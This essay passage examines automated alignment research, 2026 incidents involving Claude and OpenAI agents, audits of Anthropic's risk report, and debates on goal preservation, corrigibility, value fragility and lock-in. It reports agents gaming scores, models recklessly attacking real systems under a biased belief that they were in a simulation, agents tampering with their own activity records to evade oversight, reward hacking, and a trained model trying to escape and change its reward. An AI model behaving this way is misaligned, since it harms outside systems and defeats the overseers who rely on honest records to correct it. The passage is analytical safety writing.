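An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 tested part of the optimistic plan. Researchers asked copies of Claude to work on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of how a weak model can train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for humans and the stronger one for an AI more capable than humans.

The researchers measured success by the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

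share recovered = (*S* − *W*)/(*C* − *W*).

Here *W* is the weak teacher's accuracy, *S* is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and *C* is the strong model's accuracy if it learns from the correct answers instead. Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time and the strong model could reach 80 percent. A method that recovers none of the gap leaves the strong model at 60 percent, and one that recovers half brings it to 70 percent.

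Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and recovered 23 percent of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97 percent in five days. The copies came up with their own ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings on a forum. Their work totaled 800 hours and cost about $18,000. In the illustration, the humans' best method would bring the strong model to 64.6 percent and the agents' best would bring it to 79.4 percent.

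The agents' methods worked unevenly on other tasks. The best one recovered 94 percent of the gap on mathematics problems but only 47 percent on coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second best recovered 75 percent on mathematics and made coding worse. The main experiment also used very small models, with half a billion and four billion parameters. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they applied the method badly, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the larger model's judgements. They also found that the agents tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they were given.

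Some of the agents cheated. On mathematics problems, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher and told the strong model to choose that answer. Others worked out correct answers from the scores they received. The researchers disqualified these entries, but they had not predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. If people had relied on the score alone, they would have accepted several worthless methods as advances in alignment.

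The experiment also gives some indirect evidence about shared blind spots. When all nine agents started with the same instructions, they soon settled on a few similar ideas and made much less progress than when the researchers gave each one a different starting point, even a vague one. Wen and colleagues measured the variety of the agents' ideas, not the errors they overlooked, but copies of a model that keep having the same ideas may well overlook the same mistakes. Running more copies would then add less protection than if each copy overlooked different mistakes.

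A larger difference remains between this task and the problem people would face in an intelligence explosion. The researchers chose a problem with a single objective score and had the correct answers, but nobody has correct answers for what a superintelligence's aims should be. The strong model in the experiment also had no reason to mislead its teacher. The result is good evidence that AI can do a great deal of alignment research cheaply when people can grade the results, but grading is the hard part of most alignment problems.

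Wen and colleagues hope to extend the method to those problems step by step. If agents found a form of weak-to-strong supervision that worked in many fields, researchers could use it to train other agents to judge work that has no simple score. For now, the researchers can understand the agents' ideas in far less time than it would take to think of them. They expect the ideas to become harder to understand if training rewards only results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow. Otherwise people might be left with what Anthropic calls an "alien science", whose methods seem to work for reasons nobody can verify.

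### What the incidents of 2026 revealed

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were instructed to attack a practice target and told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed.

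Anthropic found two recurring problems. Models were reckless, meaning they were willing to cause harm to finish a task, and their reasoning was biased, in that they interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, but copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. Stronger hints that the setting was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but did not change its behaviour much, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

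These findings led Anthropic to withdraw part of its first account. In July it had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as simulated. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. Even a model that reasons in plain English may give a reason that does not explain what it does, which is a problem for any plan that relies on reading a model's reasoning, including the one in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*.

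One type of AI monitor at Anthropic had the same problem. When the company tested new monitors on records of the incidents, this type missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that no real harm was taking place. The monitor therefore failed for the same reason as the model it was checking, which violates the assumption of independence. Other monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic's audits before release had not indicated misalignment this severe.

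Other findings were more encouraging. Each incident involved one copy of Claude working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no sign that any copy had tried to hide what it was doing. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. People found a fault in one generation and reduced it in the next, as the optimistic plan requires, but they did not find a single root cause. Mythos 5 had also performed unusually badly, so successive models do not always improve.

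The agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident did both things that Anthropic did not find. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation coordinated through a makeshift message board and tried to tamper with the records of their own activity. If a model can alter the records its checkers depend on, a fault can survive even when the checkers have no blind spots.

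Flawed training exercises may be one source of such behaviour. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, a Japanese article on Anthropic's August safety update, reports that the company undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February after the model showed signs of gaming its rewards. In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training exercises for about a month while it examined them, and found that more than 10 percent had problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating.

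Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which a model had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the trained model tried to escape its confinement, attack outside systems and change its own reward. It had been less dangerous before the extra training. The experiment concentrated the flaws far more than ordinary training would, and Anthropic does not think that cheating is the only cause of misalignment. But the experiment shows how mistakes in a set of exercises could turn into a general tendency in a model trained on them. In a fully automated company, that model would write the exercises for its successor, and a month-long halt to look for mistakes would sacrifice far more progress than the halt in April did.

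### What the auditors concluded

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company does not know about. The four grounds are experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the way the company trained these particular models, and its tests of the finished models. The report considers some grounds weaker than others, but together they support a stronger conclusion than any one alone.

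This argument also assumes that Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its tests of the new ones are independent evidence. If the models could recognise tests and behave well during them, both could be misleading for the same reason. The company lists this among the report's limitations. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks models may notice tests more consistently than its researchers believe, and may understand how people monitor them better than people realise. The company also lists the possibility that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make experience with earlier generations a poor guide.

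METR reviewed the section on misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

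Their reason for agreeing matters for later generations. Good alignment methods might carry over to the next model, but limited capability will not, because developers build each new model to be more capable. A company could receive the same reassuring verdict on several models in a row and learn very little about whether it could align one capable of causing a catastrophe.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages but did neither. By September METR had also agreed to investigate the four incidents with much wider access, including permission for Anthropic's staff to share confidential information. In an earlier review, in May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that automated research posed a very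 low risk, and expected the company to revise the public version.

### Control over a model, a company's AI and humanity's goals

A company might control each of its models and still lose control of what they do together. Humanity might lose control even if the company did not. Chin and colleagues offer a way to separate these cases by applying the same conditions for control to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as a whole. They think that anyone in control needs to be able to set and change goals, and needs a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. They also need enough capacity to deal with obstacles, and the parts of the system they rely on must have compatible goals.

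For a single AI system, the conditions mean that its operators can give it a task, see what it does and stop it. Anthropic failed to see what its models were doing. One of the four incidents took place in January, but the company did not find it until August, when it was gathering records for METR and it was too late to intervene. It then searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found no others as severe.

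Control over a company's AI depends on how its systems interact. An operator who watched one of OpenAI's 1,200 agents might have seen only a few messages and missed the coordinated effort. A company also needs to know which of its models influence the training of others. If a faulty model helps write the exercises for every new model, its fault can affect all the company's AI, even if the company later retires that model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied control at the company level in a pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally.

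Humanity's control over its goals depends on more than the companies. People could keep that control even if they lost control of particular AI systems, since a hacked software repository does not stop a country from holding elections or growing food. They could also lose it through a coup or gradual disempowerment, even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish controlling AI from controlling what matters to people, although writers often assume that losing the first leads to losing the second.

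Today a fault in one Claude model affects the people who use it and the systems it can reach. If automated research let that model design its successors, and much of the economy came to depend on them, the same fault could eventually affect decisions everywhere. Having several developers with separate methods would limit the spread, a safeguard that would be lost if a single national project built one line of models.

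### What would justify handing over the research

To have a 95 percent chance of keeping control through twenty generations of AI, a company would need a failure rate of about 1 in 390 per generation. Even after twenty successes in a row, the true rate could be much higher. A process that failed 14 percent of the time would have about a 5 percent chance of getting through twenty generations, and the same chance of getting through the next twenty. The record is even weaker evidence if each new model differs greatly from the ones before it.

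Testing the checks directly would provide better evidence. Researchers could train some models with known faults, mix them with sound ones and measure what share of the faulty models each checker found, instead of assuming 80 percent. They could also estimate how often different checkers missed the same faults. These tests would cover only faults that someone had thought to plant, and Wen and colleagues did not foresee any of the tricks their agents used. Outside teams should therefore plant some of the faults without telling the company what they are.

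The company's tests would also have to predict how its models behave in real use. Before each internal release, the safety team could write down what it expected the model to do in unfamiliar situations, then later compare those predictions with the records. In 2026, Anthropic's pre-release audits failed to predict the most serious behaviour. A case for handing over research would need correct predictions over several generations of models, including some capable enough to do serious damage.

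AI systems that do research should also have succeeded at alignment problems that have no simple score. People could give them questions that human experts had answered but not published, or check their conclusions slowly and thoroughly before using them. Their methods would have to work on full-sized models. The agents' method did not when Wen and colleagues tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.

The company would need to be able to take the work back from its AI researchers, so it would have to keep people who understood the research, along with earlier models it still trusted. It could practise by stopping the AI researchers without notice and having staff trace a planted fault to its source. Anthropic could undo three days of training because its people still decided when to train and when to stop. A company that could not do without its AI researchers for a month would already have lost much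 of its ability to take the work back.

These tests can justify handing over some tasks earlier than others. An AI system can safely make training code faster if people can quickly check the result and undo the change. Handing over decisions about a successor's aims, tests and access requires much stronger evidence, because a mistake there can affect every later generation. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they use AI in high-stakes research decisions, how they oversee it and what goes wrong. Outsiders could then judge whether a company had grounds for the next step, which is safer than leaving the decision to a company in a race.

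By this standard, nobody had grounds in late 2026 to hand over the most consequential decisions. METR agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and automated research is meant to remove those limits.

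## Whether values can be preserved, and whose

A company that could reliably pass its AI's aims from one generation to the next would still have to choose those aims. Its choice might bind people who had no part in it and long outlast the company.

### Why an AI system would guard its goals

AI systems might do much of the work of preserving their own values. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that self-improving systems will tend to clarify their goals and represent them as a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. He also expected them to protect that function from change. In a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he imagined an agent that loves books. If an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them, it would spend its future destroying what it now values. The agent would resist this change because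 it judges the change by its current goal, even if its future self would be delighted with the results.

Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that an agent has a reason to prevent changes to its final goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He called this goal-content integrity. The argument doesn't apply to the means of achieving those goals, so a system whose final goal is to cure a disease would still abandon a drug that fails. Bostrom thought goal-content integrity was in a sense more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any particular copy.

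An agent sometimes has reason to change its own goals. It might want to become more compassionate than it is, or might delete part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is worth. It may also have reason to change its goals when outsiders can see them. If partners will deal only with agents that keep their word, an agent may gain by making promise-keeping a final goal and letting them verify it. It could also adopt a real desire for revenge to deter attackers.

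Häggström, the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy examined such cases in *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis* (2020). A weak AI that wants paperclips might truly give up its willingness to kill people so that they let it grow more capable. Once it was powerful, it would no longer want to harm them. But pretending to change would serve its original goal better, so this route to safety works only if people can tell a real change from a fake one.

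The argument for goal-content integrity also assumes that a system knows what its goals are. Bostrom noted that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. For example, someone may decide to have a child, expecting to love it in a way they can't yet feel. If Amodei is right that models inherit a mixture of humanlike motives, they may protect their goals less consistently than Omohundro's book lover would.

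### Why trust in a successor is hard to prove

An agent that wants to keep its goals needs successors that will pursue them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They considered an agent that acts only after proving, in some formal system *T*, that the action meets its standard, which we can call being safe. The agent wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system. It can't check the successor's proofs in advance, because the successor will face situations the agent has not foreseen. It therefore needs a general guarantee:

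if *T* proves *φ*, then *φ* is true,

where *φ* is any statement that some action is safe.

A theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 makes this guarantee worthless. If *T* can prove the guarantee for a statement *φ*, then *T* can also prove *φ*. Suppose *φ* is the statement that launching every nuclear missile is safe. An agent that could prove "if *T* proves that the launch is safe, then the launch is safe" could also prove that the launch is safe. An agent that could prove the guarantee for every action could prove every action safe, so its proofs would not distinguish safe actions from unsafe ones.

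The agent can still approve a successor that uses a weaker system, since a strong system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor could only approve one with an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offered partial solutions, but none that was fully satisfactory.

The result shows that an agent of this kind can't prove in general that its successor is safe, which doesn't mean the successor would be unsafe. Critics reply that people predict their own behaviour quite well without such proofs, and that programmers often prove useful facts about particular programs even though no method works for all of them. Defenders answer that ordinary confidence would not be enough for a system that rewrites itself a billion times, because even very rare faults would add up.

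Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the obstacle disappears for agents that reason with probabilities instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) builds on this. It defines trust as one agent not wanting to modify another when it has the chance, and sketches proofs that certain agents would trust their later selves in this sense.

Those proofs rest on strong assumptions. One kind of agent chooses its response to every possible situation in a single calculation, so it never has to trust a later decision. A more realistic agent decides case by case, but its choices can work badly together. Suppose it must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It earns $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too and earn $5 instead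 of $10, although both selves want the same thing. Demski and colleagues exclude such cases with what they call a "bold and unjustifiable assumption", and describe their results as preliminary. Nobody has a theory that would let an AI, or its makers, be certain its successors will keep its aims, so the evidence will have to come from tests for inherited faults.

### Stable goals and mistaken goals

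A system that guards its goals against change is hard for a thief, a plotter or a faulty update to corrupt, but it is just as hard for its developers to correct if those goals are bad. Developers would therefore like a system's goals to stay adjustable while they might be wrong and become stable once they are right. Developers may never know when the goals are right, and a system with the wrong goals would have every reason to tell them that its goals were already right.

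Researchers call an AI corrigible if it does not interfere when people try to modify it or shut it down. Demski and colleagues describe such an AI as trusting humans. It must give up some goal-content integrity, because it has to let people change even goals it considers good. Whether the result is good then depends on who can change its goals, since a corrigible superintelligence would serve a dictator as readily as a parliament.

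### What happens if one value is missing

Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that a future not shaped by a detailed inheritance of human values would contain almost nothing worthwhile. He imagined that a mind with nearly all our values, but not our dislike of boredom, might find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might know exactly which feelings people enjoy but not that those feelings should be about something real, so it would keep feeling that it had made a great discovery without discovering anything. He claimed that there is more than one value whose omission would be this bad, not that every omission would be.

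Leaving a value out of an AI's goals can do far more damage than getting its weight slightly wrong. Suppose a good life needs both pleasure and novelty, and its value is the amount of one multiplied by the amount of the other. With 100 units of resources to divide, the best split is 50 each, for a value of 2,500. An AI that cares only about pleasure would spend all 100 units on it, for a value of zero. An AI that cares about both but slightly overrates pleasure might choose 60 and 40, for a value of 2,400, which is only 4 percent below the best.

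Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, asked in "But exactly how complex and fragile?" (2019) whether AI's mistakes about human values would be the disastrous kind. AI programs had learned to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down everything that makes a face look right, so perhaps they could learn human values equally well. This has since become more plausible, because language models can easily explain why endless repetition would be terrible. But a system can understand a value without pursuing it, and a system that searches very hard for whatever scores highest by its own standard may find the rare cases where that standard is wrong.

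The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the fragility argument to humans in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI" (2024). If tiny differences in values lead to hugely different futures once a powerful optimiser acts on them, the differences between people matter too. A neighbour's values, thought through to their conclusions and imposed on whole galaxies, might produce a future almost as empty of value as the paperclip maximiser's. Anyone who accepts the strongest form of the argument should therefore fear other people's victory as well as AI's. But if a neighbour's future would be fairly good, then values can differ somewhat without ruining everything.

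Carlsmith emphasised how people already live with others who do not share their values. Neighbours respect one another's property, keep promises and tolerate religions they think false. They can do this without anyone's values prevailing, as long as power is divided well enough that no single set of values shapes everything. An intelligence explosion might prevent that division.

### What people would want if they knew more

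Yudkowsky had already addressed whose values an AI should serve in "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004), which suggested that the first superintelligence should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". In his simplest illustration, a man who wants a diamond is choosing between two closed boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and cares about what he wants would give him box B.

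The AI would make the same kind of correction for everyone, predicting how each person's wishes would change with more knowledge and reflection. It would then act on the wishes that most people would share. Where people would still disagree, it would mostly leave things alone. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to hold back than to act. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which could be replaced if humanity's considered wishes favored something else.

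The proposal was also meant to remove a reason for fighting over who builds the AI. Yudkowsky asked readers what they would want programmers from al-Qaeda to do if they built it first. Most people would not want those programmers to build their own present beliefs into a superintelligence, and it is fairer to follow the same rule one would want one's enemies to follow.

Reflection may not produce an answer, however. People might disagree more afterwards, because some of their present agreement depends on their not having thought things through. One person might even reach different conclusions depending on which arguments they heard first. Carlsmith regards the hope that human values will converge as a bet on human psychology, and Yudkowsky's own fragility argument makes that bet risky.

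The procedure also starts from the wishes of living humans, so animals, future people and digital minds would count only as far as those humans came to care about them. People would also have to live under wishes they do not have yet. If an AI told a religious community that its members would abandon their faith once they knew more, they could not easily check the prediction, so they could not easily tell whether the AI was preserving their deepest values or destroying them.

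### How AI could make institutions last

Nobody has yet been able to make a society's values permanent. Rulers die, heirs disagree, and officials reinterpret the founding texts. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in "AGI and Lock-in" (2022) that AGI would remove these causes of change. They concluded that with AGI it would be technically possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that competently pursued them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

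Digital storage would keep the values intact. Suppose each copy of an institution's goals has a 1 percent chance of corruption every year. A single copy would last about a century on average. If nine copies are compared every year and any that differ are corrected to match the majority, the goals are lost only when at least five copies are corrupted in the same year. If the failures are independent, that happens about once in 80 million years. More copies or more frequent comparisons would extend that time almost without limit.

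The meaning of a text can change even when the text is perfectly stored, as judges find when they apply old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing minds as well. If the founders had their brains digitally copied, the institution could run a copy, explain a new situation to it and ask what the founders had meant. It could then reset the copy so that the conversation did not change it. The institution could also run similar checks on AI officials and replace any that had drifted.

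The institution would also need working alignment methods and enough power to put down rebellions and survive disasters. With those, it could last largely regardless of whether its locked-in values were cruel or kind. The argument does not show that anyone will build such an institution.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes less extreme ways values could become fixed. Two countries could program their automated armies to enforce a treaty forever, even if both later regretted it. Religious believers could use advances in neuroscience to make themselves and their children unable to lose their faith. Settlers in space could make an early division of resources permanent, because star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. None of these requires a world dictator, and the people who chose them might all be sincere.

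### The opposite worry

The economist Robin Hanson fears that our values are already changing too freely. In "Beware Cultural Drift" (2024) and later essays, he argues that the world once had many small cultures, often close to starvation or war. Cultures that adopted harmful customs tended to shrink or disappear, so the customs that lasted mostly helped people survive. Trade, travel and mass media have since merged most of these cultures into a few very large ones. Peace and wealth let these large cultures survive even when their customs are harmful, and their norms change faster than norms used to. Hanson's main evidence is that birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries.

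He expects small, inward-looking groups with many children, such as the Amish, to grow while the dominant culture shrinks. He thinks a world government would make matters worse by removing the remaining competition between societies. Even if its constitution fixed a few values, everything else could keep drifting.

Hanson judges a culture by whether it can sustain itself, but a culture can do that without being good. Selection also favoured cultures that conquered their neighbours and kept slaves. Stronger competition after an intelligence explosion might select for societies that replace people fastest, as Kulveit and colleagues fear. Hanson has also argued that much fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our distant descendants would have strange values even without AI. That is a good reason not to compare AI with a future in which human values never change. But children learn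 their values from people who love them and have to live alongside them, and an AI's values might change without any such influence.

### Between drift and lock-in

If people prevent their values from drifting, they may preserve their mistakes. In the *Better Futures* essays (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with slavery, brutal punishments or the subjugation of women, and that often even the victims could not see that these were wrong. A Roman emperor with the means to lock in Roman values would have made slavery permanent. We have no reason to think ours is the first generation without a comparable error, and our treatment of farm animals is an obvious candidate.

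If people leave all their values open to change, they may lose some that were right. Later generations could abandon democracy as earlier ones abandoned slavery, and might see the change as progress. AI systems that are very good at persuasion could bring about such a change for whoever controls them, so leaving values open does not guarantee that people will be free to think them through.

One response is to make procedures permanent and leave values open. A constitution can protect free speech, elections and the right to leave without saying what people should believe. But somebody has to make those protections hard to repeal, and any mistakes in them will last too. For example, if the constitution gives every copy of a digital mind a vote, the minds that copy themselves fastest will soon control the government, but if copies can't vote, billions of beings may have no protection.

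Christiano's reason for postponing a handover to AI applies here too, because a society that waits can still lock in its values later but can't undo that choice once it has made it. This favours waiting, provided that nobody else can use the delay to seize power. MacAskill therefore suggests making some commitments explicitly temporary. A treaty on AI or space could expire after a set period unless its members renewed it.

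### What people can leave to later AI

Delay is harder during an intelligence explosion, when a century of technological progress might arrive within a decade. One strategy is to solve alignment first and leave all other problems to aligned superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, there is little point in preparing detailed rules for nanotechnology now if it will arrive late in the explosion, after AI has become a much better adviser than any human.

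Other problems will come too soon for a superintelligence to help with them. A group of people could use AI to seize a country before there is a superintelligence to help stop them, and any later superintelligence would belong to that group. Some useful measures also take years, since countries need time to negotiate treaties and voters usually have to wait for an election to replace a leader. Norms can also become fixed early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on the use of space by about 2027, and the previous one had lasted nearly sixty years with little change.

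Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China each value a share of resources at its square root, so the first gains matter most. A guaranteed 20 percent is then worth about 0.45, while a 20 percent chance of everything is worth only 0.2. Both countries would benefit from agreeing that the winner will give the loser a fifth. After one wins, it gains nothing from the agreement and will keep it only if compelled to. The same reasoning applies within a country, where nearly everyone can agree to forbid a dictatorship before they know who might become the dictator.

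Even when a decision can wait, people can influence now what advice they will get later. An AI adviser might flatter a president or challenge his assumptions, and it might advise only a few officials or the whole public. Developers and governments will settle much of this before superintelligence arrives, by deciding how AI systems should behave and who may use them.

### Whether survival is enough

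MacAskill argues in *Better Futures* that people concerned about the long term should work on improving the futures in which we survive, as well as on preventing extinction and AI takeover. He writes *S* for the chance that we survive, meaning that we avoid a near-total loss of value this century, and *F* for the value of the future if we do, as a share of the best we could realistically achieve. The expected value of the future is *S* × *F*. Guaranteeing survival would add (1 − *S*) × *F*, while raising every future in which we survive to that best achievable level would add *S* × (1 − *F*).

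Suppose the chance of survival (*S*) is 80 percent and the expected value of the future given survival (*F*) is 10 percent of the best possible, figures close to MacAskill's own views. Guaranteeing survival would then add 2 percent of the best possible value, while perfecting the surviving futures would add 72 percent, or 36 times as much. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 percent would do as much good as removing every risk to survival.

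Improving the surviving futures offers the larger gain only if *S* is greater than *F*. MIRI's leaders put the chance of survival below 10 percent unless governments act. If *S* and *F* are both 10 percent, each gain is worth 9 percent, and if *S* is any lower with *F* unchanged, survival matters more. People who disagree about takeover will therefore often disagree about MacAskill's priorities, even if they share his ethics.

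His low figure for *F* is harder to accept, because he and Moorhouse apply it even to a future that most people would call a utopia. They imagine a hundred billion happy people who are free and at peace, with nature restored. These people could still own digital minds and mistreat them without realising it. They might fill space with blissful beings that have no friends or knowledge, even though friendship and knowledge were what mattered. Or they might stay in one solar system when they could have filled a galaxy with good lives.

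On one view, a future's value is the product of several factors, so a future that scores 80 percent on each of four scores only about 41 percent overall. This resembles Yudkowsky's argument that value is fragile, but here the mistakes can all be human ones, even if AI is aligned. Both arguments face the same objection, that factors should be added instead of multiplied if they can partly make up for one another.

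MacAskill and Moorhouse's way of measuring value implies that, if the imagined utopia is worth less than half the best future, a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the best future and a 40 percent chance of extinction is more valuable than the utopia for certain. They do not say that anyone should take the gamble, since it might be wrong to risk other people's lives. Many readers will instead conclude that the utopia is worth more than half, particularly if they doubt that a galaxy of happy strangers is billions of times better than a solar system of them.

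*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, argues that a small target is not necessarily hard to hit. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because engineers aim to build them. Similarly, people who cared about doing what is best could steer towards the best futures, perhaps by trading with those who cared about other things. For example, someone who wants to preserve the Earth and someone who wants to fill distant galaxies with good lives could both get most of what they want. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people will aim for the best futures, and threats could spoil the trades.

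The reader's reply *Thoughts on William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* calls the central argument surprisingly robust but says it often relies on too much speculation about how the future will go. MacAskill thinks the best objection to his view is the difficulty of making a lasting difference to *F*. He wants people to aim for "viatopia" rather than commit to a particular ideal. Viatopia is a condition in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral views can flourish and people make major decisions after careful thought, so that society can find its own way to a very good future.

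### What each view has to preserve

The hope for a new order under human direction depends on goal-content integrity more than any other view does, because the AI systems would have to keep their controllers' aims. The controllers would also have to leave others free to change those aims, or everyone would have to live with one group's mistakes. In the safest form of this order, AI would firmly protect a few limits on power and remain open to correction on nearly everything else.

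People who fear a takeover need either an AI that has learned human values in enough detail or one that people can keep correcting. Yudkowsky's fragility argument implies that the first kind would have to learn those values very accurately. Building the second kind requires much less knowledge of ethics, but it preserves only the values of whoever corrects it.

Storing human values accurately would do little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because stored values, like those of vanished civilisations preserved in museums, need not affect what happens. People would need to retain enough influence over economies and governments for their values to keep affecting what happens, even as those values change. An AI that faithfully carried out the wishes people had in 2026 could disempower their grandchildren, who may want different things.

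Successionists need to preserve much less of humanity, but it is harder to verify that they have preserved it. Shiller's argument depends on consciousness surviving the handover, and preserving human opinions, however faithfully, would not make up for losing it.

People who expect institutions to set the pace of change rely on elections, courts and markets to revise values as people learn. They have the least need for a theory of which values are correct, because they expect to have decades to correct mistakes. A fast intelligence explosion would not allow that much time, and people would have to decide much earlier which of their values should be hard to change.
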